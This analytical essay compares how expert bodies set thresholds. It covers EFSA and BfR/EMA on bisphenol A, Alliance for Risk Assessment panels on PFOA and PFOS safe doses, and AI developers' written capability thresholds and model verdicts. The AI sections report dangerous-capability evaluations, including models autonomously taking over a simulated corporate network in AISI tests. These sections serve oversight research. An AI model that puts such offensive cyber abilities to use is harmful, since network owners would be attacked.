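| Remaining uncertainty | Fixed factor of 50 | Probability distributions |
| Tolerable daily intake (ng/kg) | 0.2 | 200 |

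BfR had commented on EFSA's draft during the public consultation, so it was not a blind second panel, and it reassessed only the effects that EFSA had singled out. The comparison is therefore less independent, but the two limits were still far apart.

### Tracing the thousandfold gap

BfR quantifies only one of its objections, the one about converting doses from mice to people. EFSA took its conversion factor from a study that measured bisphenol A in the blood of one or two mice for an hour after a single dose. BfR preferred two other studies that followed enough animals for 24 hours and gave clearly different results. BfR believes that EFSA's choice of study alone made the limit 10 to 100 times too low.

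If that is right, EFSA could have used the same immune effect and the same factor of 50 and still set a limit between 2 and 20 nanograms. The critical effect, the choice of studies and the treatment of uncertainty would then have to explain the remaining 10- to 100-fold difference, of which EFSA's additional uncertainty factor accounts for only a factor of 2. This split is approximate because BfR based its limit on rats, which need a different conversion from mice, and because the estimate comes from one side of the dispute.

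BfR rejected the immune effect for several reasons. The mice with more Th17 cells were healthy, and nobody knows whether a raised count causes the inflammatory diseases in which it occurs or merely accompanies them. Drugs that counteract the cells have failed in trials against several of those diseases. Researchers in a large American study gave rats bisphenol A from the womb until the age of two and tested for more than 530 possible effects on their immune systems. They found no harm at any dose, including the highest, which was 125 million times EFSA's new limit. However, BfR acknowledged experiments in which bisphenol A worsened existing inflammation in sick animals.

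BfR also doubted the dose in the key mouse experiment. The researchers had kept the animals in polycarbonate cages, which can release bisphenol A, and had not tested the feed for it. The mice had probably taken in more than the recorded dose, so BfR considered the study unsuitable for calculating any limit.

### What counts as harm

The result mattered to EMA because bisphenol A can leach from packaging into medicines. European law requires the two agencies either to resolve a scientific disagreement or to publish a joint account of it. They met in November 2022 but did not resolve their disagreement over bisphenol A.

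EMA accepted that the mice had more Th17 cells but disagreed with EFSA about what the increase implied. Toxicologists call such an early change an intermediate endpoint, and the final harm, such as asthma or infertility, an apical endpoint. EMA will base a limit on an intermediate endpoint only if direct evidence shows that it is on the causal path to the final harm. EFSA will infer the link from the whole body of research, even if no single study shows both the early change and the disease.

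In their exchange over the immune evidence, EMA cited the American research programme, which had found no immune toxicity at low doses. EFSA replied that the programme had not measured Th17 cells in mice. EMA answered that an effect seen in mice was not later seen in rats. EFSA conceded that Th17 cells do not directly cause the common type of allergy, which works through IgE antibodies, but pointed to their role in psoriasis and some forms of asthma. Its experts had also estimated the probability of a link to disease in a formal exercise.

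The second most sensitive effect was fewer ovarian follicles, the structures that hold eggs, in mice. EMA objected that a single study reporting only ratios could not show impaired fertility in mice, let alone in women. EFSA considered the finding consistent with premature reproductive ageing and noted that standard guideline tests would not measure it. EMA also did not accept reduced sperm motility alone as evidence of lower fertility, partly because rodents can compensate for it. BfR, which also criticised EFSA, based its limit on sperm count, a related measure. EMA did not propose a limit, but it might not have agreed with BfR's.

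Much of the European population may fall between the competing limits. According to EMA, Europeans' urine contains less bisphenol A than a daily intake of 4,000 nanograms would produce, but far more than an intake of 0.2 nanograms would. EMA took this as another reason to question whether such small amounts have any effect. EFSA holds that exceeding a tolerable intake does not always cause harm, because harm depends on how far and for how long people exceed it.

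The agencies attributed their disagreement to their guidelines, which give them different purposes, methods and definitions of harm. The thousandfold gap therefore reflects differences between the two institutions as well as between their experts. A second EFSA panel working under EFSA's guidelines might have set a value much closer to 0.2 than to 200.

*European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023), a perspective in an endocrinology journal, defended EFSA's new limit, arguing that the weight of evidence clearly supported it. It praised EFSA for following a plan fixed in advance and for including academic studies that did not follow regulators' test guidelines. In December 2024 the European Commission banned bisphenol A from most materials that touch food, so EFSA's assessment prevailed in European law, although the scientific disagreement remained.

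A third group, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), reviewed four studies of sperm in 2024. Two were the rat studies on which BfR had based its limit. The other two had found no effect, and the FDA considered them methodologically strong, whereas the results of BfR's two were hard to compare. According to COT, the FDA kept its existing no-effect dose of 5 million nanograms per kilogram a day, about 190 times BfR's starting point. Both agencies considered the same organ and the same two studies that found an effect, so neither the immune cells nor the conversion from mice can explain this gap.

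### Three teams estimate a safe dose of PFOA

PFOA and PFOS are long-lasting fluorinated chemicals, part of the family known as PFAS, and both stay in the human body for years. Estimates of a safe dose of PFOA ranged from 0.0015 nanograms per kilogram a day, in a draft from EPA, to 160, a difference of more than 100,000-fold. In 2022 the Alliance for Risk Assessment, which organises collaborative projects in toxicology, set out to narrow that range. *Range of the Perfluorooctanoate (PFOA) Safe Dose for Human Health* (2023), by Burgoon, Clewell and colleagues, reports the resulting range as 10 to 70 nanograms per kilogram a day.

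In a design resembling a repeated-panel experiment, an advisory committee created three teams, gave them identical tasks and told them not to discuss the tasks with each other. After each stage, the teams presented their findings on a conference call and tried to reach a consensus. The Alliance for Risk Assessment's *Range of the PFOA/S Safe Dose* includes notes of these calls, which show what the teams thought before they merged their views.

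The first call, in January 2023, dealt with how PFOA acts on the body. The second, in February, dealt with the critical effect, and the third, in March, with the safe dose.

| Team | Critical effect, February | Provisional safe dose, March (ng/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence too weak to choose one | 3,000 to 9,400, or 300 to 515,000 by another method |
| 2 | Impaired development in rodents | 11 to about 600 |
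| 3 | Effects in monkeys, mainly on the liver | None stated, but "similar to" team 2's |

The teams gave three different answers about the critical effect, although all three refused to base a limit on studies of people. Their doses were also far apart. Team 1 divided the no-effect doses from two mouse studies by the traditional factor of 100, and the lowest result was five times team 2's highest. Team 1's other range came from human data on how quickly the body clears PFOA. Participants thought this range was so wide because the team had combined two separate uncertainties in one factor. The notes still record a consensus that the teams' positions "appear to overlap".

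The final range came from a shared calculation. Participants agreed to use one source for the rate at which people clear PFOA and to use its data to account for differences between people. A preliminary estimate put the factor for those differences at about 9. They also agreed to consider a factor of 3 for gaps in the evidence. A smaller group of volunteers would then calculate the range and send everyone a draft. Most of the figures the teams had brought to the call were above 70 nanograms, so the range of 10 to 70 shows that these scientists could agree on a method, not that three teams reached the same range separately.

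Nine of the 24 team members took part in that call, including two from team 3. Michael Dourson, the project's organiser, presented team 3's initial findings after speaking with one of its members.

### How separate the teams were

The teams had heard each other's reasoning twice before they estimated a dose. Nobody on the January call disagreed when participants dismissed changes in cholesterol and vaccine response as a basis for a safe dose. All three teams then rejected the human studies in February. Teams 1 and 2 had raised doubts about those studies in their January presentations, so they may well have reached that view separately, but Team 3 had heard both presentations before it reported.

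The teams also shared material. Team 1 based its February findings on a research summary written by Therese Manning, one of its members, and Jackie Wright, a member of team 3 who worked at the same Australian consultancy. Team 2's figure for monkeys used a benchmark calculation by Laura Green of team 3 and her colleague Edmund Crouch.

Members volunteered or accepted invitations. The advisory committee planned to invite people who had already shown interest, advertise on social media and approach scientists with known expertise. Fourteen of the 24 members were consultants, four came from universities, three from government, two from non-profit organisations and one from industry, counting retired members under their former employers. The notes do not record how the organisers assigned people to teams, and nothing suggests they did so at random.

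The Alliance later repeated the exercise for PFOS. In *Estimating safe doses of Perfluorooctane Sulfonate (PFOS)*, Dourson, Green and colleagues (2025) declare that they received no outside funding for it. They also disclose that several authors' employers have done paid work on PFAS, and that one author, who had served on team 2 for PFOA, had been an expert witness for defendants in PFAS lawsuits. In 2002 West Virginia hired Dourson's organisation to convene a panel on a safe level of PFOA in drinking water. When the Trump administration nominated him to run EPA's chemical safety programme, the Environmental Defense Fund called his account of that work "incomplete and misleading".

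This weakens the teams' agreement as evidence of what a separately recruited group would have concluded, though it doesn't show that the teams were wrong about PFOA. The same caution applies to another panel that participants cited in January, which had questioned the use of vaccine responses. The chair of the Alliance's calls and a member of team 3 co-wrote that panel's 2023 paper (Garvey et al.).

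### The dispute over how long PFOA lasts

The rate at which people clear PFOA matters because it turns a safe concentration in blood into a safe daily dose. The calculation is

safe dose = safe blood concentration × clearance, where clearance = (ln 2 × volume of distribution) ÷ half-life.

The volume of distribution describes how widely the chemical spreads through the body, and the half-life is the time the body takes to get rid of half of it. If the true half-life is twice as long as a panel assumes, the safe dose is half what the panel calculates.

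An earlier Alliance project, also with three working groups, examined the half-life. Campbell, Clewell and colleagues argued in *The Conundrum of the PFOA human half-life, an international collaboration* (2022) that many studies had overestimated it because people kept taking in PFOA while researchers tracked its decline. They preferred a single 2013 study of how much PFOA people excrete in urine. Post, Birnbaum and colleagues, from two state regulators and several universities, objected in *Letter to the editors regarding "The conundrum of the PFOA human half-life"* (2022), and Campbell and colleagues replied in the same volume of the journal. The teams still agreed the following March to take clearance from the 2013 study, so the critics' objection also applies to the safe-dose range.

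It cannot explain most of the gap between the Alliance's range and the strictest official limits. EPA's *Human Health Toxicity Assessment for Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) and Related Salts* (2024) puts the safe dose at 0.03 nanograms per kilogram a day. The bottom of the Alliance's range is about 330 times that dose. EPA's final figure is 20 times the figure in its earlier draft.

The larger cause is whether a panel trusts studies of people. The Minnesota Department of Health started from a blood concentration of 2.8 nanograms per millilitre, which it linked to weaker antibody responses to a childhood vaccine, and divided by 3. It took that starting point from California's environmental health agency, so the two states did not judge it independently. Team 2's starting point for monkeys was 19,000 nanograms per millilitre. The two differ almost 7,000-fold before anyone applies an uncertainty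 factor or a clearance rate.

Scientists outside the Alliance have also declined to use the human data. The Food Safety Commission of Japan's *Per- and Poly-fluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS) (Chemicals and Contaminants)* reviewed the reported links with liver enzymes, cholesterol, birth weight and vaccine responses, but did not base its limits on any of them. The commission judged that the increases in liver enzymes and cholesterol were slight and had no established connection with later disease. It relied on animal studies and set a tolerable intake of 20 nanograms, which is within the Alliance's range. This is better evidence of reproducibility than the agreement among the three teams, because a government body reached the result through its own review.

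### The same exercise for PFOS

The Alliance's teams held their calls on PFOS from March to July 2024 and completed their results that December. Their estimates ranged from 20 to 100 nanograms per kilogram a day, while official estimates ranged from 0.1 to 60. All three teams again judged the human studies unreliable and used studies of monkeys and rats instead.

The close match with the PFOA range is weak evidence that a new panel would agree, since 19 of the 24 team members had served on the PFOA teams. The PFOS teams also worked together more closely than the PFOA teams had. After the PFOS teams' third call, the organisers encouraged them to collaborate on the safe dose. Crouch, by now a member of team 2, calculated the benchmark doses that everyone used. The final range reflects differences between animal studies within one set of calculations, so it doesn't measure how far the teams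 differed.

For example, the teams took a blood concentration in monkeys of 32.8 micrograms per millilitre, a cautious estimate of the level that enlarges the liver by 20 per cent. They divided it by 3 for differences in sensitivity between monkeys and people, by 2.1 and 3 for differences among people, and by 3 because the study was short:

32.8 ÷ (3 × 2.1 × 3 × 3) = 0.58 micrograms per millilitre of human blood.

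Multiplying by a clearance of 0.13 millilitres per kilogram a day gives about 75 nanograms, which Dourson and colleagues list as 70. The same calculation for a rat study, without the factor for a short study, gave 20 nanograms.

Even one analyst with one data set had several defensible starting points. Using liver weights for 31 monkeys, Crouch estimated critical blood concentrations from 7.9 to 55 micrograms per millilitre, depending on whether he analysed the sexes separately or together and how large a change in the liver he counted. He rejected the lowest estimate for statistical reasons, but another analyst could have accepted it and proposed a limit for monkeys about a quarter as high.

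### Shared studies and separate limits

Dourson and colleagues also list how government bodies derived their limits for PFOS, which shows where the derivations differed. The bodies did this work between 2017 and 2024, so the later assessments could use some newer studies.

| Body | Starting evidence | Point of departure, as a human dose (ng/kg a day) | Total uncertainty factor | Safe dose (ng/kg a day) |
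|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, 2024 | People | 1.13 | 10 | 0.1 |
| Australia's health research council, 2024 draft | Animals | 290 | 300 | 1 |
| Food Standards Australia New Zealand, 2017 | Animals | 600 | 30 | 20 |
| Health Canada, 2018 | Animals | 1,500 | 25 | 60 |

Health Canada's point of departure was about 1,300 times EPA's because the two agencies chose different evidence. Its limit was only 600 times as high, because Health Canada divided its point of departure, an animal dose, by a larger uncertainty factor. Between the two Australian bodies, most of the difference came from the uncertainty factors. These differed by a factor of 10 and the points of departure by a factor of 2, so one limit was twenty times the other.

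Access to the same studies therefore did little to ensure that groups set the same limit for any of these chemicals. Experts still had to decide which studies to believe, whether an early biological change counts as harm and how to convert an animal's dose to a human one. Limits were much closer when groups chose to believe the same studies, as the Alliance and Japan did for PFOA. Even groups that rely on the same experiment may set different limits. According to Dourson and colleagues, the Australian research council calculated its draft limit of 1 nanogram from a benchmark dose for a 28-day animal study. The council had more confidence in the highest dose that caused no harm in that study, and starting from that dose would have given a limit of 22 nanograms.

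## AI developers' written capability thresholds compared

AI developers state most of their capability thresholds in words, so the gap between two developers' thresholds can't be calculated the way it can for two agencies' limits on a chemical. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind describe similar dangers in biology and AI research, but they differ on whom the model must help, what they compare its help with and how much harm must follow. They also draw on each other's policies, so the similarities are weak evidence that a separate panel would set the same threshold.

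### Who writes the thresholds

Company staff write the thresholds, with some outside advice. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them in consultation with the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. At OpenAI, an internal group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group oversees the *Preparedness Framework* and approves the threat models (accounts of how a model could contribute to severe harm) behind the thresholds. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company traces the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and identifies the minimum abilities a model would need. Corporate governance bodies, which the framework does not name, review each update. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, calls the governance section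 thin and says the company still relies on its own judgment.

Outsiders have influenced the wording informally. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI thanks external researchers and "industry peers" for their contributions. Anthropic clarified one threshold in April 2026 after readers pointed out an ambiguity. It also provides for outside reviews of its risk reports, but the reviewers assess its reasoning about particular models and do not choose the thresholds.

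These procedures have little in common with a standard-setting exercise such as an Angoff panel, whose organisers can at least report how much the judges differed. Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind records in its policy how many people chose a threshold, what each would have chosen alone or how far apart those choices were.

Outside researchers have compared the finished policies. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, covers twelve companies. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on the three companies discussed here. Neither comparison had a second panel set a company's threshold independently, so neither can show whether a different panel would set a different threshold.

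The texts also change often. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) listed version 3.4 of its policy, from July, as current. Google DeepMind's version 3.1 dates from April 2026 and OpenAI's second version from April 2025. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), but it was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

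### Biological and chemical weapons

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | Harm | Ability or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Nothing stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Ability |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | Ability |
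| OpenAI, High | "Novice" actors | Tools available in 2021 | Known biological or chemical threats | Ability |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or no human at all | Nothing stated | A highly dangerous new threat, or a regulated one made without human help | Ability |
| Google DeepMind, tracked level | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Significant but not severe | Outcome |
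| Google DeepMind, critical level | Actors with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | "Severe scale" | Outcome |

Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's High threshold are the closest match. Both concern a model's ability to help someone with a basic technical background. But OpenAI's threshold covers help with creating a threat, while Anthropic's covers help to "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon. A model that helped someone create a weapon but not deploy it could cross OpenAI's threshold and stay below Anthropic's. Anthropic's threshold also requires the potential for catastrophic damage. OpenAI's threshold sets no minimum harm, although its framework as a whole concerns severe harm.

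The baseline can matter as much as the description of the weapon. For example, if a novice succeeded at a test task 10 per cent of the time with the tools of 2021, 20 per cent with the best AI models of 2023 and 30 per cent with a new model, the new model would triple the success rate against the first baseline but raise it by only half against the second. Two panels could therefore accept the same test results and disagree about whether the model gives significant uplift. Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, is for now close to OpenAI's, which is limited to the tools of 2021. The two will differ more if other kinds of software improve, because only Google DeepMind's baseline can include new tools.

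Unlike the other two companies' thresholds, Google DeepMind's also require the uplift to result in additional expected harm, which depends on how many people would attempt an attack as well as on what the model can do. Experts who agreed about a model's abilities could still disagree about the number of attackers.

OpenAI and Anthropic base their upper thresholds on different users. OpenAI's Critical threshold covers a model that enables an expert to develop a dangerous new threat. Anthropic's covers a model that replaces the expert, so that a well-resourced team no longer needs to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Until February 2026, Anthropic's upper threshold instead concerned help for state weapons programmes with "moderate" resources. Google DeepMind has no separate threshold for novel weapons.

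None of the three companies gives a number for how much help would meet its threshold. They use "significantly", "meaningful" and "uplift", each of which a panel could reasonably apply to a wide range of test results. Anterola and colleagues tried to derive a common numerical threshold for biology from expected harm, but found the available evidence too limited to support one.

### Cyberattacks

Anthropic has no cyber threshold. In its policy before 2026, it described a worrying ability to enhance or automate sophisticated attacks, but wrote that the exact threshold and safeguards were "not clear at present". It dropped the category in its February 2026 rewrite and had not restored it by version 3.4. It still tests its models for these abilities, as Anterola and colleagues note, but no particular result commits it to stronger safeguards.

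OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to attacks at scale. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in which the company placed a model at Critical for the first time, describes that level as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind has one threshold, "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale. Neither company specifies the attacker. Google DeepMind again compares the model's help with a world without generative AI, while OpenAI gives no explicit baseline.

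Anterola and colleagues judged that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, and that a common version is feasible. But they point out that a model could meet OpenAI's High threshold and not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's describes an ability and Google DeepMind's describes an outcome. The two thresholds may therefore not be set at the same level. OpenAI's Critical threshold has no counterpart at either of the other companies.

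Their formula for expected harm shows how the two can separate:

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × harm per success.

Suppose attackers make 1,000 attempts a year, each success costs the victim $5 million, and a model raises the chance of success from 1 to 2 per cent. The additional expected harm is 1,000 × 0.01 × $5 million, or $50 million a year. If attackers made 10,000 attempts, the same model would add $500 million. A panel applying OpenAI's wording could give the same verdict in both cases, but one applying Google DeepMind's would first have to forecast the number of attempts and then decide whether the resulting harm counts as severe.

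### Automated AI research

All three companies also have thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research, a category OpenAI calls "AI self-improvement". The developer is the main user of such AI, and the danger is indirect because faster progress could bring other dangerous abilities before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's thresholds therefore measure work or speed and don't specify an amount of harm.

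| Threshold | Compared with | Required change | Ability or outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, replacement | Its entire research and engineering staff | Full substitution at up to five times the cost | Ability |
| Anthropic, acceleration | The expected pace of progress and the fastest sustained pace without much AI help | Double the rate, observed or expected | Outcome |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team working to improve AI capabilities | Full automation at roughly the same cost | Ability |
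| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Historical rates of progress | "Substantially" faster | Outcome |

These pairs look alike but would give different results in ordinary cases. An AI system that could do all the research at three times the cost of the staff would meet Anthropic's replacement threshold but probably not Google DeepMind's automation threshold. If progress became 60 per cent faster, Google DeepMind might well call that substantial, but Anthropic requires a doubling. Anthropic can also act on a forecast. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it announced in November 2026 that it had met its research threshold because of what it expected from future models. A forecast would not meet Google DeepMind's acceleration threshold, which applies only once a model "has been used" to speed up progress.

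Even so, Anterola and colleagues found this the easiest of the three domains to harmonise. They concluded that a minimum threshold based on the observed rate of AI progress would already cover all three companies' wording. The thresholds can therefore be expressed in a common unit, but this doesn't show that the companies would choose the same value.

### How a company's own wording shifted

Anthropic's research threshold seemed precise but could be read in two ways. The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in April that readers could take this to mean doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, as it had intended, or doubling the productivity of researchers.

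Panels using the two readings can reach different verdicts. In the company's illustration, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). If AI tools double researchers' productivity and this doubles the pace of efficiency improvements, efficiency rises ninefold in a year. Computing power still triples, so the combined gain is 27-fold, equivalent to a year and a half of normal progress. A panel using the productivity reading would find that the model had crossed the threshold, but a panel using the rate-of-progress reading would not. Reaching 81-fold without faster growth in computing power would require efficiency to improve 27-fold, three times its usual pace.

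A second ambiguity led to another revision in July. Staff had discussed how to treat a case in which overall progress held steady or slowed but would have been much slower without AI tools. Anthropic decided that such a case would not meet the threshold, because AI would only be offsetting a slowdown from other causes. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". It had also revised its threshold for novel weapons in May, so it changed or clarified thresholds three times in the five months after the rewrite.

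Such revisions differ from disagreement between panels, because Anthropic was learning from experience and described the April edits as mostly clarifications. But if Anthropic needed two attempts to settle its own threshold's meaning, a separate panel working from the February text could easily have read it differently. Anthropic also acknowledged that month that ruling out its earlier research threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind likewise accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

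### A threshold with a number in it

The only clear numerical comparison is between laws that use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The American figure, which California uses in its law on frontier AI, is 10^26.

The American compute threshold is exactly ten times the European one, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations falls between them. If the compute used for leading models grew fourfold a year, they would cross the American threshold about 20 months after the European one. Nobody can calculate the gap between "meaningful" assistance and "significant" help in this way, though it could be just as large.

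Compute thresholds are precise, but compute is only a proxy for what a model can do, and a developer can improve a model's abilities without using much more of it. Legislators set the two thresholds and attached different legal duties to them, so the tenfold gap does not measure disagreement between expert panels. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal requirements, depends on compute thresholds, while its Preparedness Framework does not.

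### Twelve policies with a common ancestor

METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published policies, all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. It listed eleven of the policies as covering chemical or biological weapons, ten as covering cyberattacks (which Anthropic has since dropped) and six as covering automated AI research. Despite this overlap, METR described each policy as "unique", and noted that xAI and Magic relied heavily on numerical test scores, unlike most of the others.

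The companies agree less on the meaning of individual terms. OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. Microsoft calls someone with an education in science or engineering a "medium-skilled actor" and has a separate category for low-skilled ones. It rates a model High if the model gives a medium-skilled actor meaningful help with a known weapon, and Critical if it significantly lowers the barriers for a low-skilled actor. Someone who took OpenAI's "novice" in its everyday sense would therefore match OpenAI's High threshold with Microsoft's Critical one. G42, an Abu Dhabi company, refers to a person with "only introductory biology experience", who could belong in either of Microsoft's categories.

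The companies' written thresholds are like an exam board's description of a borderline candidate with no pass mark set. Each time developers judge a model, they still have to decide whether it meets the description, like the educators who disagreed over NAEP's descriptions of its achievement levels.

The policies are also not independent of each other. METR, which later documented their convergence, contributed to it by introducing the idea of such policies in 2023. The first company adopted one that September. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish similar policies, and four more joined later. The promise called for thresholds, so their presence in most of the policies is weak evidence of what each company would have done alone.

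The three companies have borrowed from each other more directly. Google DeepMind cites Anthropic's policy updates and OpenAI's framework among the sources that informed its own. OpenAI credits industry peers, and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that it had always hoped others would draw on its policy. Company frameworks have also served as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the EU, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Matching texts may largely reflect one organisation's judgment, as with the chemical limits that many governments took from ACGIH.

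### Could they have reached the same view separately?

The companies may have borrowed from each other, but they also face the same threats and consult some of the same research, so they might have arrived at similar thresholds by analysing the problem well. In biology, for example, Google DeepMind focuses on actors with low to medium resources because it reasons that they are likely to gain the most from a model's help. A separate panel could choose the same group for the same reason without having read anyone else's policy.

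The remaining differences give this view some support. Anthropic dropped its cyber category while the other two companies kept theirs, and Google DeepMind has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation that Anthropic's policy lacks. Companies that simply copied each other would not differ in this way, so their agreement on biology might reflect each company's own judgment.

But selective borrowing would produce the same pattern, since a company can adopt the parts of a rival's policy it finds persuasive and ignore the rest. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same threat research to groups that had not seen the existing policies and ask each to write a threshold. The existing policies cannot serve as that test because the companies, like the PFOA teams, knew each other's reasoning before they decided.

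Shared analysis also explains some parts of a threshold better than others. It could plausibly lead separate panels to the same list of dangers and the same kind of attacker. It is much less useful for deciding how much help is "significant" or how much expected harm is "severe", because those choices depend on how much risk the panel will accept as well as on the evidence. The companies' texts agree most on which dangers to consider, and largely leave the amount of help or harm to whoever applies them.

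## Similar AI models judged by different developers and outside bodies

Comparing how two developers judge AI models of similar ability is like comparing two panels that marked the same paper, but much less controlled, because each company judges its own model, with its own tests and wording, at a time it chooses. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic reached matching verdicts on biological weapons and automated AI research in September 2026. They differed on cyberattacks, where OpenAI gave its model the highest rating in its framework and Anthropic had no threshold to apply.

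### A simulated network attack in April 2026

The closest thing to a common cybersecurity test is The Last Ones, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The test simulates a company network that a model must take over in 32 steps. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. A model can use up to 100 million tokens, the units of text it processes, on each attempt.

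Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, in 3 of its 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anterola and colleagues list GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released the same month, at 2 out of 10. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview and published further results in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

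| Complete takeovers in 10 attempts | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier results | 2 | 3 |
| Later results | 3 | 6 (newer version) |

Anterola and colleagues compare 2 successes for GPT-5.5 with 6 for Mythos Preview, but the GPT-5.5 result is from an earlier period. Results from the same period are closer. Even 3 successes against 6 is weak evidence of a difference, because two equally capable models with nine successes between them would split at least that unevenly about 37 per cent of the time. There is better evidence that the newer Mythos Preview was stronger in its results on AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower. The newer Mythos Preview was the first model to take over that network, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

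OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 High in cyber. Anthropic had dropped cyber from its policy two months earlier, so it had no cyber rating for Mythos Preview, but it did not release the model to the public. ITPro describes a restricted release to partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Cisco. Anthropic also launched an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure critical software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 with what it called its strongest safeguards to date (OpenAI, 2026).

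The ratings alone therefore made OpenAI look more cautious, although Anthropic restricted its model more. Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger, and Epoch AI notes their argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Anthropic kept the same approach in June, when it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone, with safeguards that block high-risk cyber and biology tasks. In collaboration with the US government, it also gave a small group of defenders Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted.

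The AISI test could not have settled either company's verdict. The simulated network had no active defenders, and a model was not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it could attack well-defended ones. Results also depend on the token limit. Anterola and colleagues report gains of up to 59 per cent when the limit rises from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. Two panels that agreed on everything except how much computing power an attacker would have might still rate the same model differently.

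OpenAI's High rating also covers a wide range of ability. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber. It averaged about 11 of the 32 steps and never took over the network. Claude Opus 4.6, released by Anthropic that month, averaged 16 steps and had no rating. Two companies could therefore both rate a model High while one thought it had barely qualified and the other thought it was close to Critical.

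### Three biology verdicts in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 stronger safeguards as a precaution, although it had not established that the model had crossed the company's threshold for help with biological weapons. In August OpenAI treated GPT-5 as having High capability in biology, as it had with ChatGPT agent, without definitive evidence that it did. In November Google DeepMind judged Gemini 3 Pro to be below its own threshold.

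Gemini 3 Pro was the newest of the three models and, on most general tests, the most capable. A single panel applying one threshold to all three would probably have been at least as strict with Gemini 3 Pro as with the others. Gemini 3 Pro may have been weaker in biology than in other subjects, or Google DeepMind's tests may have been harder. Its threshold, unlike the other two, also requires additional expected harm.

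The companies may also have required different amounts of proof. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. A company that acts on that basis can treat a model as dangerous while thinking it probably isn't. The invented panels below word their threshold identically.

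| Invented panel | Estimated chance that the model has crossed | Chance at which the panel acts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 10% | Treat as crossed |
| B | 30% | 50% | Not crossed |
| C | 90% | 50% | Treat as crossed |

Panels A and B hold the same view of the model but give opposite verdicts. Panel C gives the same verdict as A, although A thinks the model has probably not crossed the threshold and C is nearly sure that it has. Anyone who sees only the verdicts would wrongly conclude that A agrees with C about the model and disagrees with B.

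### Two companies in September 2026

Two more recent verdicts are easier to compare because the companies published them two days apart. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026), a document about a model's tests and safeguards, on 1 September. It covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September.

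| Danger | OpenAI on Astra | Anthropic on Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Treated as High, as a precaution | Treated as over the threshold, as a precaution |
| Novel biological or chemical weapons | Below Critical | Below the threshold |
| Automated AI research | Below High | Below the threshold |
| Cyberattacks | Critical | No threshold |

The companies agree wherever both have a threshold. They also gave their models the same virology test, from the non-profit SecureBio, so their reference scores are directly comparable. Anthropic considers a score notable if it reaches 22.1 per cent, the average among the virologists who took the test. OpenAI uses 31 per cent, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score. Both figures come from the same group of experts, but OpenAI's is 1.4 times as high because it is based on a strong expert instead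 of an average one.

That disagreement had no effect in September, because Astra scored 56 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 58. A model that scored 25 per cent would have passed one company's mark but not the other's.

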